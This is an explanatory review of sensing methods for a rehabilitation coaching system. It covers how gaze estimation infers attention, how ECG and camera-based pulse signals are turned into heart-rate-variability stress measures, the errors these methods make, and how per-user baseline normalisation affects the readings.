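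A detector has less information when a face is turned or covered. *ReFace* offers some hope, because a network given only the bottom-left quarter of the face scored 55.67%, about a third of a percentage point below the full system. That gap would be one clip in a test of 300. But Gkikas and colleagues trained the network on that same quarter, so the result doesn't show how well a detector trained on whole faces would work when part of the face is hidden, as happens when a patient wipes their forehead or looks down at a sore hand.

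## How is attention read from gaze and head position?

The main evidence for an attention detector is a face turned away from the camera, which is a problem for pain detectors. Developers usually treat looking at the exercise screen as attention, as in the rehabilitation trainer. The software may misjudge where the patient is looking, or judge it correctly and still be wrong about whether the patient is paying attention.

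### From a face to a point on the screen

A gaze estimator takes a cropped picture of the face and returns two angles: yaw, how far the person is looking to the left or right, and pitch, how far up or down. These angles give only the direction of gaze, so working out what the person is looking at also requires the positions of the eyes and the screen.

Bishay, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads*, set out the calculation for people watching advertisements at home. They measure positions from the camera and assume that it sits in the plane of the screen, with the viewer's face parallel to that plane. If the pupil is at (xₚ, yₚ, zₚ) and the gaze direction is (x_d, y_d, z_d), the line of sight meets the screen at

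x = xₚ + t·x_d and y = yₚ + t·y_d, where t = −zₚ / z_d

This value of t brings the depth to zero, the depth of the screen. If the resulting point lies within the screen's edges, the viewer counts as attentive.

Suppose a patient sits 60 cm from a laptop screen that is 34 cm wide. She faces its centre and reads a score displayed 14 cm to the right. Her true gaze angle is arctan(14/60), or about 13.1 degrees. If the estimator errs by 4.4 degrees to the right, it returns 17.5 degrees. This places her gaze 60 × tan 17.5°, or about 19 cm, from the centre. The edge of the screen is only 17 cm from the centre, so the software wrongly classifies her as looking away.

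An error of the same size towards the screen can hide a real distraction. If she looks at a phone 4 cm beyond the edge, a 4.4-degree error puts the estimated point about 1 cm inside the screen. When she looks at the centre, the error would have to be nearly 16 degrees sideways or 9 degrees vertically to move the point off the screen.

### How large the gaze errors are

The 4.4 degrees in this example is the average error of a standard model trained on ETH-XGaze, the dataset that the rehabilitation trainer's gaze network was also trained on. *FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) measured this error on ETH-XGaze's test images. On laptop webcam images from another dataset, the same model's error doubled. On a third dataset, GazeCapture, its error was 8.5 degrees, worse than the 7.8 degrees it would have had if it always predicted the average gaze direction.

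Calibration can reduce the error. The user looks at dots in known positions, and the software corrects its estimates to match. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested this on 505 people using their own computers and Chiasm, a tracker made by a company the two researchers co-founded. Participants calibrated the tracker, looked at test dots, played a three-minute game that encouraged head movement, then looked at more dots. Another 101 people did the same with WebGazer, a free tracker. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) also used WebGazer, in a national sample, and estimated its error from how far each viewer's average gaze position was from everyone else's on the same picture.

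| Gaze estimator and conditions | Typical error | Shift on a screen 60 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-XGaze model, own dataset | 4.4° | 4.7 cm |
| ETH-XGaze model, laptop webcam images | 9.1° | 9.6 cm |
| Li and Soleymani's larger model, same laptop images, trained on other datasets | 5.1° | 5.4 cm |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.3° | 2.4 cm |
| Chiasm, after the game | 3.6° | 3.8 cm |
| WebGazer, just after calibration | 4.3° | 4.5 cm |
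| WebGazer, after the game | 5.9° | 6.2 cm |
| WebGazer, national sample | 3.7° | 3.9 cm |

Some models have lower published errors. *CapStARE* (2025) reports 2.65 degrees on the laptop images after training on ETH-XGaze alone. That figure does not come from Li and Soleymani's common test procedure, so the gap between it and 9.1 degrees may partly reflect differences in testing.

Movement probably explains only part of Chiasm's decline. Its error had already risen to 3.2 cm before the game, when the researchers switched from pulsing dots to still ones. Glasses also increased the error, which after the game was 5.0 cm for people wearing them and 3.7 cm for everyone else. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) describes another tracker that pauses when users move too far from their calibrated position and prompts them to move back. This is reasonable in a survey, but a patient practising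 reaching movements might trigger the pauses repeatedly.

### Learning "screen" and "away" from examples

In the gearbox study, Prajod and colleagues took a network trained to estimate gaze, froze the layers that extract visual features and retrained the rest to classify a person as looking at the robot, looking at the table, or distracted. They needed only 720 pictures, 30 per class from each of eight people, who looked where the researchers told them to. The network learns which head and eye positions go with each class, without calculating where the line of sight lands.

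In a leave-one-subject-out test on these guided pictures, accuracy averaged 94.3%. It fell to 81.6% on videos of people doing the assembly work without being told where to look. The networks still recognised at least 94% of looks at the table, but only 61% to 67% of distraction, largely because of the idle gazing at the table. Live use would be harder, because the researchers had discarded images in which the face detector failed or the eyes were not clearly visible.

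The rehabilitation trainer's detector was 84.6% accurate at telling whether a person was looking at the screen or away, but this accuracy was also measured on pictures taken for the purpose. Judging by the gearbox result, the detector would probably do worse during real exercise.

A detector of this kind also depends on where the camera is. The trainer's network was trained on pictures taken with the camera on top of the screen. If a patient sitting 60 cm away moves the camera 30 cm to the left and looks at the same spot as before, her gaze points about 27 degrees further to one side of the camera, and the network may classify her as looking away. Moving the screen causes the same problem. The developers would then have to retrain the final layer on new pictures of people looking at the screen and away from it. The geometric method only requires entering the new camera position or repeating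 the dot calibration.

To avoid calibration, Bishay and colleagues subtracted each viewer's average gaze position over the whole recording, which works if people mostly look at the screen. Without this step, F1 fell from 0.504 to 0.330 on real desktop sessions and from 0.628 to 0.560 on phones and tablets, where the camera's position varies less. A live coach could not use this average because it requires the whole recording. The correction would also be inaccurate for a patient who spends much of the session looking elsewhere, because their average gaze position would no longer be on the screen.

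Head position is a less precise signal than gaze because people can look away by moving only their eyes, but software can track the head even in video too poor to track the eyes. Bishay and colleagues use head position when the gaze estimate is unreliable. Adding it raised F1 on the desktop sessions from 0.504 to 0.531. They also count a viewer as inattentive if the software finds no face for more than a second. This was correct in 81% of the cases they could interpret, but the correct cases include faces hidden by a hand or an object. In therapy, this rule could misclassify a patient whose exercise involves holding a hand in front of the face.

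### Engagement as observers rate it

Other developers train classifiers on observers' opinions of how engaged someone looks. The usual dataset is DAiSEE, which *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025) describes as 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 people watching educational and recreational videos. Most of the people were university students aged 18 to 30. According to *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025), ten annotators voted on each clip. The labels cover engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, with four levels for each.

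Very few of the clips show disengagement. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, counts 61 clips with very low engagement, 455 with low, 4,422 with high and 3,987 with very high. In the test set, only 88 of 1,784 clips are in the two lower levels (*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement*, 2025). A program that always answered "high" would be right 49% of the time. If researchers merged the four levels into two, the same program would be right 95% of the time but would identify no disengaged students. Results are modest against that 49% baseline. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) cites an advanced network that stayed below 60% on the four-level task.

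Li compared eleven methods on DAiSEE. The best averaged F1 for engagement was 0.37. Always answering "high" would score about 0.17, or 0.22 if the two lowest levels count as one. The method with the highest accuracy across all four states detected 11% of the clips showing confusion and 15% of those showing frustration. A simpler method detected 62% of each, but wrongly flagged about 60% of the other clips. The four published scores for Li's new labelling method average 0.40, which puts it behind four of its competitors, although Li reports a mean F1 of 0.48 and presents it as the best overall.

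Larger networks were not consistently better in this comparison, and Li suspects that the labels limit performance. The rare states have few examples, and Li describes the raters' agreement as moderate and singles out frustration. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* also attributes inconsistent labels to ambiguous cues. Someone sitting still in front of a video may be absorbed or bored, and a rater can see only the face. Engagement is closer than gaze direction to what a therapist wants to know, but its labels are less certain than those in a gaze dataset, where researchers told people where to look.

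### When looking and attending come apart

*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026), a review of 53 studies, reports that learners' minds wander during about 30% of study time. If a patient's mind wandered as much while they watched the screen throughout a 15-minute session, a perfect gaze detector would record 15 minutes of attention, although the patient had been attentive for only about ten and a half.

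No behavioural or brain signal identifies mind wandering with certainty, so researchers rely on self-report. They interrupt learners to ask what they were thinking about, or ask them to report lapses as they notice them. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) cites an earlier study whose facial-video detectors scored 25% above chance within a dataset and 14% above chance on a different one. Bodonhelyi and colleagues describe a study that used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity during real university lectures. Its detectors worked well when trained and tested on the same person but poorly on anyone else.

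The opposite error happens when someone attends to something away from the screen. A patient guiding a weak hand towards a handle may need to watch the hand while listening to the coach. A detector that classifies gaze only as "screen" or "away" would count this as distraction. Visual neglect, a squint or autism can also affect where a person looks without any lapse in attention.

Developers could count looking at the hand as attention, as Prajod and colleagues did with the table. That would stop the false alarms, but a patient staring idly at a resting hand would then count as attentive, which is the same problem as with the gearbox. Prajod and colleagues suggest also tracking body posture and how close the hands are to the table. A rehabilitation robot already records whether the handle is moving, which could help to show whether the patient is working or waiting.

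For some uses of gaze, the detector only has to be right about where a person is looking, and no conclusion about attention is needed. For example, in a later study of 37 people, Prajod, Lavit Nicora and colleagues examined whether a look towards the robot could serve as the signal to begin a joint step (*Gaze Detection and Analysis for Initiating Joint Activity in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2023).

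### Gaze and performance in attention training

Attention training gives a more direct test, because the software can compare where people look with how well they do on the task. Leichert, Koke and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops*, tried an attention-training system with 13 people with intellectual disabilities at their workplace in Germany. Participants solved maths problems in up to five daily 20-minute sessions. An on-screen character, Flobi, gave them points for looking at the screen and spoke to them when they looked away.

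The system flagged inattention when a person's gaze moved more than 0.22 radians (about 12.6 degrees) to either side for over 30 milliseconds, roughly one frame of ordinary video. In the laptop example, this rule would flag the patient when she reads her score, even if the gaze estimate were perfect. The threshold was also centred on a gaze angle of zero, but only three participants had an average sideways angle close to that. Some participants submitted correct answers while the system classified them as looking away.

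Leichert and colleagues report no correlation between measured attentive time and correct answers. On the last day, attentive time fell for every participant present except one, but there was no matching drop in correct answers. The sample was too small to rule out a relationship, and the flawed threshold would have made one harder to detect. Some participants may also have found the problems easy enough to solve with divided attention. One kept typing answers while replying to a member of staff.

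Eye movements may be more informative when software uses more than their direction. Bodonhelyi and colleagues describe a study that used eye-tracking features to detect mind wandering during a recorded lecture. More frequent mind wandering was associated with poorer learning, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in learning outcomes, so even a perfect detector would be a poor guide to how well a particular person was learning.

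Leichert and colleagues also saw a detector change how one participant worked. They had set it to ignore downward looks so that people could use the keyboard, but Flobi still reprimanded him for looking down to type. This irritated him at first, but after several reprimands he began to look at the keyboard less and the screen more. The change did him little harm, but similar reprimands could teach a patient who is relearning to use a hand to stop watching it.

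## How is stress read from the heartbeat, and can a camera replace the ECG?

Stress affects the heart through the nerves that regulate it, so a detector can find signs of stress in the heartbeat without interpreting the patient's face or gaze. It needs the exact time of each beat, which the rehabilitation trainer gets from an ECG chest strap that someone has to fit before every session. The trainer already films the face, and ordinary video can show the pulse, so the camera might be able to replace the strap.

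### How nerves change the timing of the beats

The heart's natural pacemaker, a small patch of tissue in its wall, would fire about 100 times a minute without outside signals. Two branches of the autonomic nervous system, which runs the organs without conscious effort, adjust that rate. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up, for example during exertion or danger, and the parasympathetic branch slows it through the vagus nerve. The parasympathetic influence is stronger at rest, which is why most people's resting pulse is well below 100.

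The vagus nerve can delay the next beat, whereas sympathetic changes take several seconds to build up. Differences between one R-R interval and the next therefore come mainly from the parasympathetic branch. Many of these differences follow the breath, because vagal activity weakens as a person breathes in, which brings the beats closer together, and recovers as they breathe out.

In a typical stress response, parasympathetic activity falls and sympathetic activity rises. The heart beats faster and more evenly, which lowers RMSSD. But a fast pulse doesn't show which branch caused it, and both branches respond to many things besides stress. Kong, Choi and colleagues caution in *A Multimodal Autonomic Sensing Framework for Objective Assessment of Patient Responses* (2026) that heart rate and HRV are not direct measures of sympathetic activity.

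### From the ECG to a row of statistics

A raw ECG contains noise as well as heartbeats. The trace drifts slowly up and down, mains electricity adds interference at 50 or 60 Hz, and muscles add fast noise whenever the person moves. Prajod and André, whose method the trainer follows, remove most of this with a filter that keeps only frequencies from 8 to 20 Hz, where the spike of each beat stands out best. The spike lasts 80 to 120 milliseconds (ms) in a healthy adult. The software takes its highest point as the R peak and calculates statistics from the R-R intervals.

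| Statistic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean heart rate | 60 divided by the average R-R interval in seconds |
| SDNN | Standard deviation of the intervals, or how widely they spread around their average |
| RMSSD | Square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals |
| Low-frequency power | Strength of the rhythms in the intervals that repeat every 7 to 25 seconds (0.04 to 0.15 Hz) |
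| High-frequency power | Strength of the rhythms that repeat every 2.5 to 7 seconds (0.15 to 0.4 Hz) |
| SD1 | Spread across the diagonal of a Poincaré plot |
| SD2 | Spread along the diagonal of a Poincaré plot |

A Poincaré plot shows each interval against the next. Two equal intervals give a point on the diagonal, and a sudden change gives a point away from it. SD1, the spread across the diagonal, therefore measures quick changes, and SD2, the spread along it, mostly measures slow ones. SD1 is almost exactly RMSSD divided by √2, so a classifier that has one gains nothing from the other. The trainer's 22 statistics overlap in several such ways, so they contain less information than 22 independent statistics would.

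Suppose an ECG gives four intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 ms. Their average is 820 ms, so the mean heart rate is 60 / 0.82, or about 73 beats per minute. The successive differences are 50, −60 and 50 ms, which gives

RMSSD = √[(50² + 60² + 50²) / 3] = √2,867 ≈ 53.5 ms

Suppose the software misses the peak between the second and third intervals. It merges them into one and lists 800, 1,640 and 840 ms. The differences become 840 and −800 ms, and RMSSD jumps to about 820 ms.

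In a full minute of similar beats, one missed peak would lower the mean heart rate by only about one beat per minute but raise RMSSD from 53.5 to about 147 ms. Because stress usually lowers RMSSD, this mistake could make a stressed patient look relaxed. It could also affect six results in a row, since Prajod and André calculated the statistics over 60-second windows that started ten seconds apart.

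Some methods of catching such errors need a person. Kong and colleagues checked and corrected every detected peak by hand. In *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings* (2026), Woelk, Garfinkel and colleagues had a reviewer inspect every ECG and dropped 20 of 97 participants because the signal was too poor. In *Quality and Similarity Indicators for Video-Based Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Fusion* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues found no usable beats in 16 of 49 recordings from one ECG lead in a public dataset and had to switch to other leads. An ECG is the best available reference for beat timing, but a live system needs an automatic check that the recording is usable.

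### How long the recording has to be

A window must be long enough to contain several cycles of the rhythm being measured. At 0.04 Hz, the lower edge of the low-frequency band, one cycle takes 25 seconds, so a 60-second window holds only 2.4 cycles. The result depends heavily on where in the cycle the window starts, and a slow drift in heart rate can be mistaken for a rhythm. At 0.15 Hz, where the high-frequency band begins, the same window holds nine cycles.

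The 1996 Task Force guidelines, written by European and North American heart specialists, recommend five minutes for short recordings. By their standard, high-frequency power needs about one minute of recording and low-frequency power about two, so the trainer's one-minute window is too short for low-frequency power and the ratios that depend on it.

RMSSD needs a shorter recording because it uses only neighbouring beats. According to the review *Monitoring Training Adaptation and Recovery Status in Athletes Using Heart Rate Variability*, one minute is generally enough for RMSSD, but frequency measures need at least three to five minutes. *Dynamic heart rate variability for classification of arrhythmia burden* (2026) uses 60-second windows for the same reason. *Pulse vs. R-R Interval* cites two studies in which one-minute and standard-length recordings agreed almost perfectly, but limits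 this conclusion to controlled rest.

That limit matters in therapy. At rest, each minute resembles the next, so a short recording can replace a long one. During exercise, the heart rate may change throughout the five minutes, and the two recordings would then measure different things. Averaging over five minutes could hide a minute of real stress, so the longer recording isn't necessarily better.

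Even a minute is too long to wait for some purposes. Kong and colleagues wanted to detect a patient's reaction to a cold stimulus on a tooth, so they gave their network the R-R intervals and their rate of change instead of the usual HRV statistics. A therapy system could do the same to respond sooner, but its developers would need training data labelled with when the stress began.

### The dispute over low-frequency power

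High-frequency power is fairly easy to interpret, because it mostly reflects the parasympathetic changes in heart rate that follow breathing. Many researchers have read low-frequency power as a measure of sympathetic activity, and the ratio of the two (LF/HF) as the balance between the branches, with a high ratio meaning that the sympathetic branch dominates. Their evidence is that the ratio tends to rise when people stand up or do stressful mental tasks, both of which increase sympathetic activity.

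Critics reply that the parasympathetic branch produces much of the low-frequency rhythm too. Atropine, a drug that blocks the vagus nerve's effect on the heart, removes most of this rhythm. Low-frequency power also falls during hard exercise, even though sympathetic activity increases greatly. Many critics attribute the rhythm largely to the reflex that keeps blood pressure steady, which works through both branches.

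The ratio of low- to high-frequency power can also rise without any increase in sympathetic activity. If high-frequency power halves and nothing else changes, the ratio doubles. Slow breathing can raise it too. The high-frequency band covers 9 to 24 breaths a minute, so a patient who relaxes by taking six breaths a minute shifts the breathing rhythm to 0.1 Hz, in the middle of the low-frequency band. A system that treats a high ratio as stress could then give a stress warning while the patient is relaxing.

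The LF/HF ratio can be confusing to interpret. In *Clay field therapy for complex PTSD*, Démurger and Pomini (2026) recorded a 58-year-old woman's ECG during ten sessions of therapy in which she worked clay with her hands. They used LF/HF as an index of the balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity. In the last session the ratio peaked at 18.5 and 12.2, which on that reading would mean extreme sympathetic dominance. But the peaks came during hand movements that the researchers had classed as centering, and her RMSSD was highest in that session, which they took as a sign of parasympathetic activity.

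Missed or false beats may be a simpler explanation. SDNN reached 460 and 647 ms during the two peaks, and 647 ms is about the length of a whole interval at 93 beats per minute. Intervals that vary by as much as their usual length suggest such errors, as in the worked example. Démurger and Pomini applied an automatic correction, but it may have missed some errors while she was pressing her hands into the clay.

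The critics are more convincing, at least about the ratio as a measure of sympathetic activity. A classifier can still use the ratio, because it only needs a pattern that separates the labelled examples. But the ratio becomes misleading when a system shows it to a therapist as a reading of the patient's "sympathetic balance".

### What else changes the heartbeat during therapy

Exercise causes much the same changes as stress. Parasympathetic activity falls as soon as a person starts to move, and sympathetic activity rises as the work gets harder. Heart rate goes up and RMSSD goes down, whether or not the person finds the exercise stressful.

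Heart rate can vary widely during exercise. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, Chen and Nordling (2026) recorded people sitting on an exercise bike, first without pedalling and then while following instructions to change speed and resistance. For a typical participant, the middle half of the heart-rate readings spanned 4 to 5 beats per minute without pedalling and 13 to 18 while cycling.

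A steady rise in heart rate also makes SDNN and RMSSD diverge. Suppose a patient starts exercising and their heart speeds up smoothly from 80 to 100 beats per minute over one minute. The intervals shrink from 750 to 600 ms, which gives an SDNN of about 43 ms. RMSSD is under 2 ms because each interval is almost the same as the one before. The SDNN suggests a variable heartbeat and the RMSSD an extremely regular one, but both values reflect only the start of exercise.

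Mental effort doesn't always lower RMSSD. In *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment* (Nešković and Miljković, 2026), 29 people sat quietly and then drove in a simulator, where dense fog came down without warning. According to their ECGs, average heart rate rose from 71 to 82 beats per minute, but RMSSD stayed almost the same, at 44 ms at rest and 45 ms while driving. The 20-second windows may have been too short to show a small change. Still, a detector that relied on RMSSD alone would have missed a response that was obvious from heart rate.

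Speech affects the heartbeat because it changes breathing, replacing an even rhythm with quick breaths in and long breaths out. The trainer's stress detector may have learned partly to recognise talking, because the people in its training data, WESAD, spoke during the stressful tasks but had little reason to while resting or watching videos. If so, it could classify a calm patient as stressed when they chat with a therapist. Testing the detector on people who are talking calmly would show whether this happens.

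Posture also affects HRV. When a person stands up, blood pools in the legs and the heart speeds up to keep blood pressure steady. Woelk and colleagues suggest that future tests compare lying with standing, because HRV differs more between these postures than it did between the groups of people they studied. A patient who gets up from a chair several times during an exercise would trigger this response each time.

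Even waiting for something changes the heart rate. Woelk and colleagues showed people a word such as "Injury" and, a few seconds later, a matching picture. The heart slowed after the word, briefly recovered, then slowed again before the picture appeared. Averaging over a minute would largely remove these changes, but they could cause errors in a system that tried to detect stress within seconds.

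Pain also affects the heartbeat. Kong and colleagues recorded 49 dental patients while a dentist touched their teeth with a very cold cotton pellet. Their network used R-R intervals, skin conductance and a measure of nerve activity in the skin to distinguish no response from a mild or intense one. It detected 75% of the responses and correctly identified 85% of the non-responses. Skin conductance contributed most, followed by R-R intervals. A stress detector that has never seen examples of pain might report the same change as stress. This would often be partly right, since pain is stressful, but a coach that suggested a relaxing break in response would not address the patient's sore shoulder.

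Researchers separate these influences mainly through experimental design. Kong and colleagues also touched teeth with an uncooled pellet to distinguish a reaction to cold from a reaction to touch. Torres and Elsayed had people do the same tasks with and without a pressure cuff. A developer could likewise record patients doing the same exercise calmly and then under time pressure, and check whether the detector distinguishes the two.

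Démurger and Pomini compared the first and last three minutes of each session, when the patient was seated and her hands were still. This removes the effect of hand movement but not of speech, because she was talking to the therapist both times. Her heart rate averaged 92 beats per minute during the closing conversation, higher than while she worked the clay, so that conversation was not a calm baseline. Her heart may still have been recovering from the work, or the conversation may have upset her.

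A therapy system could also wait for a pause in the exercise, so that it compares rest with rest. But its readings would not show how the patient felt during the movement, and the heart can take more than a minute to settle after exertion. Detecting stress while the patient moves requires training examples of calm people making similar movements, which WESAD does not include.

### How a camera sees the pulse

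Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood into the small vessels of the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light, so the skin changes colour slightly with every wave. A camera can record this change even though the eye cannot see it. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* explains that the method uses the same principle as a finger clip, without touching the skin.

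The software finds the face, discards areas such as the eyes and mouth, and averages the red, green and blue values of the remaining skin in each frame. Green usually shows the pulse best because haemoglobin absorbs green light strongly. Simple methods use only the green values, while more advanced ones combine all three colours to cancel some of the changes caused by movement and lighting. A filter then keeps only the frequencies that could be a pulse.

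The software can find the average pulse from the strongest rhythm in the whole recording, so a few unclear beats among 70 in a minute hardly matter. RMSSD requires the time of every beat, which is harder to pinpoint in the colour signal because it rises and falls smoothly, without the sharp peak of an ECG. At 30 frames a second, the frames are also 33 ms apart, more than half the 53.5 ms RMSSD in the worked example.

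The effect of timing errors can be calculated. Suppose the software misplaces each beat by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, independently of the others. The difference between two successive intervals depends on three beat times, and it counts the middle one twice. The errors therefore add 6σ² to the average squared difference:

measured RMSSD ≈ √(true RMSSD² + 6σ²)

With σ at 20 ms, a true RMSSD of 53.5 ms is measured as about 73 ms, and a true RMSSD of 15 ms as about 51 ms, more than three times the true value. The relative error is largest in people with low RMSSD, and stress tends to lower RMSSD. The average heart rate over a minute barely changes, because only the errors in the first and last beats affect it.

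The pulse wave often has two peaks per heartbeat, which can also cause mistakes. *Beyond Motion Artifacts* (2025) describes software counting both peaks. Doing this at only some beats makes RMSSD much less accurate. If it happens at every beat, the measured pulse rate doubles but RMSSD can still look reasonable, so a reasonable RMSSD doesn't prove that the software has found the right beats.

Even a perfect camera would measure something slightly different from an ECG, because the pulse wave takes time to travel from the heart to the skin, and that time varies from beat to beat with blood pressure and the tightness of the vessels. *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of healthy people, most of which used sensors that touch the skin. In the eight studies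 that could be pooled for RMSSD, the average difference from the ECG was small, at 0.19 of the ECG's standard deviation. But most of these recordings were made at rest. Agreement varied more during exercise and stressful tasks, and the researchers warn against treating the two measures as interchangeable.

A finger clip or wristband would avoid many of the camera's problems, but its readings can also be unreliable during therapy sessions, because patients move and talk. *Signal Quality Assessment and Reconstruction of PPG-Derived Signals* cites studies in which even small movements or a conversation weakened the agreement between heart-rate variability measured from the pulse and from the ECG.

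### Errors at rest and in motion

Recent camera studies find the average pulse well when people sit still. Their results for RMSSD, and for pulse during movement, are much worse.

| Study | Activity | Length of each reading | Average error in pulse (beats per minute) | Average error in RMSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woelk and colleagues, best method | Sitting still at a computer | 16 to 56 seconds | 1.7 | 11 ms |
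| Woelk and colleagues, simple peak-finding | Same recordings | 16 to 56 seconds | 2.1 | 46 ms |
| Nešković and Miljković | Sitting at rest | 20 seconds | 2.2 | 81 ms |
| Nešković and Miljković | Driving simulator | 20 seconds | 1.9 | 82 ms |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Watching emotional film clips | 10 seconds | 6.0 | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Stressful tasks | 10 seconds | 13.1 | Not measured |
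| Chen and Nordling | Cycling | 5 seconds | 15 to 19 | Not measured |

The first two rows come from the same videos of 77 people. Simple peak-finding located individual pulses, while the best method tracked how the pulse's frequency changed over time. Switching to the best method hardly affected the average pulse but cut the RMSSD error by three quarters. A developer who reports only the pulse error could therefore have a system that is useless for HRV.

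Even the best method is too inaccurate to assess an individual patient. For 95% of recordings, its RMSSD should fall between about 24 ms below the ECG's value and 31 ms above it, so a patient with a true value of 40 ms might get a reading from 16 to 71 ms. It also missed an 11 ms difference between women and men that the ECG showed. Woelk and colleagues think camera-based HRV is good enough for comparing large groups, but for individuals they would trust only the average pulse.

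Nešković and Miljković's RMSSD errors are larger than the RMSSD itself, which averaged about 44 ms. Since RMSSD cannot fall below zero, errors of that size must mostly be overestimates, as the timing calculation predicts. The method may be less accurate without an ECG than the published figures suggest, because the researchers used the ECG to choose the part of the face that gave the most accurate pulse and to set the width of a filter. The more accurate version of the analysis took about three minutes to process every 20 seconds of video, which is far too slow for live use.

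Nešković and Miljković point out that neither the camera nor the ECG showed a significant change in RMSSD between rest and driving. This is weak support for the camera, because a very noisy measurement would probably show no significant change either. Their pulse results are more convincing, because the camera did detect the rise in heart rate during driving, although the difference looked much smaller relative to the noise than it did on the ECG.

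The most worrying result for stress detection comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested seven ways of extracting the pulse on recordings of five people doing stressful tasks. The best method had an average error of 13.07 beats per minute, almost the same as the 13.13 from always guessing 79, a typical value from other recordings. The methods overestimated slow pulses and underestimated fast ones. When the pulse was 90 beats per minute or more, their readings were 6 to 33 too low on average, so they tended to hide the rise in pulse that a stress detector relies on.

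Five people is a small sample, and ten-second readings are harder than one-minute ones. Combining the seven methods and giving more weight to the clearer signals reduced the pulse error by about 11% across four datasets, compared with a plain average. Discarding the 30% of readings with the poorest signals also helped, though in therapy those readings might come from the moments when the patient is moving most.

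Cycling was the hardest test in the table. Chen and Nordling trained a separate network for each activity, and the cycling network still made large errors after training on other people riding the same kind of bike. Part of the error may come from the reference, which was a finger sensor rather than an ECG. Two ways of reading the pulse from that sensor differed by an average of 5 to 9 beats per minute during cycling. This disagreement makes the 15 to 19 figure uncertain, but it also shows that a finger sensor would have trouble with the same exercise.

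Most rehabilitation exercises involve less movement than cycling, but they often bring the hands near the face. Woelk and colleagues found that their camera did worse when people moved more, when their hands were visible, when the light was dim and when people had darker skin. In *A Video-Based Technique for Heart Rate and Eye Blinks Rate Estimation* (2021), Ronca, Giorgi and colleagues asked 15 students to lift small objects out of a game board without touching the edges, much like an exercise for hand control. Almost all of them leaned in so far that the camera lost their faces, and the researchers had to drop the task. In the driving study, 68 of 74 video segments were lost for one participant who kept their head down.

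Grimaces also disrupt the camera's pulse reading, because they crease the skin and change its colour. Dhamaniya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos*, worked around this in newborns by using only the forehead, choosing its least disturbed patches and keeping the cleanest clip from each video. This is reasonable for a finished recording, but a live system that did the same would tend to discard its pulse readings when the patient showed pain.

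*Motion-Based Confidence Score to Support the Practical Application of rPPG Methods* describes movement and outside light as frequent causes of false alarms in camera-based health monitoring. A therapy system could reduce these false alarms by reporting no reading whenever the face moves too much. A camera could then provide a usable average pulse for a seated patient who pauses between exercises, but a stress detector that depends on RMSSD would still need the ECG.

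## What does a per-user baseline correct, and what does it miss?

Resting RMSSD differs so much between people that no single cutoff for a low value suits everyone, even with a perfect ECG. A detector that reports stress whenever RMSSD falls below 25 ms would do so all session for a patient who rests at 20 ms, but would miss a patient who drops from 80 to 40 ms under pressure. Heart rate has the same problem, since the normal resting range for adults is 60 to 100 beats per minute.

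*A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection* (2026) lists age, sex, fitness and sleep among the influences on HRV that are not specific to stress. It warns that classifiers trained on pooled data from many people may detect differences between those people instead of stress. Developers use baseline normalisation to remove these differences, expressing each reading relative to the same person's resting values.

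### Two patients with the same drop

Min-max scaling, which the rehabilitation trainer uses, needs the lowest and highest resting values:

scaled value = (x − baseline minimum) / (baseline maximum − baseline minimum)

The lowest resting value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The other common method, the z-score, counts how many standard deviations a reading lies from the resting average:

z = (x − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

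Two hypothetical patients both average 40 ms at rest and fall to 15 ms during a hard exercise. The first patient's resting values ranged from 30 to 50 ms, so the reading scales to (15 − 30) / 20 = −0.75. The second patient's ranged from 38 to 42 ms, so the same reading scales to (15 − 38) / 4 = −5.75. The second score is almost eight times the first for the same 25 ms drop.

The z-score has the same weakness. If each patient had five evenly spaced resting values, their z-scores would be −3.2 and −15.8. A percentage change does not depend on the spread and is −62.5% for both.

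A classifier may not treat −5.75 as severe stress, even though a person might. Prajod and André used a support vector machine that compares each new reading with stored training examples and gives less weight to those further away. A reading far from all of them gets much the same result whatever its value, and that result could be "not stressed".

### How little five minutes contains

Dividing by the spread makes sense in principle, because a 25 ms drop is more unusual in someone whose RMSSD varies little. But a short baseline gives a poor estimate of the spread. Each RMSSD value covers 60 seconds, so the trainer's five-minute baseline holds only five separate values.

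Suppose one patient's resting values follow a bell curve around 40 ms, with a standard deviation of 5 ms. In a baseline of five values, the gap between the highest and lowest would be roughly 5 ms or less about one time in 20, and roughly 19 ms or more about as often. The baselines of the two invented patients could therefore almost have come from the same person on different days.

Overlapping the windows produces more values but little new information. With a new window every 10 seconds, as in Prajod and André's study, five minutes gives 25 values. *Stressor Type Matters!* (Prajod, Mahesh and André, 2024) used a new window every second, which would give 241. The extra windows may catch a high or low that falls between the five separate ones. But they all come from the same 300 seconds, so a patient who happened to be steady during that time still gets a narrow range.

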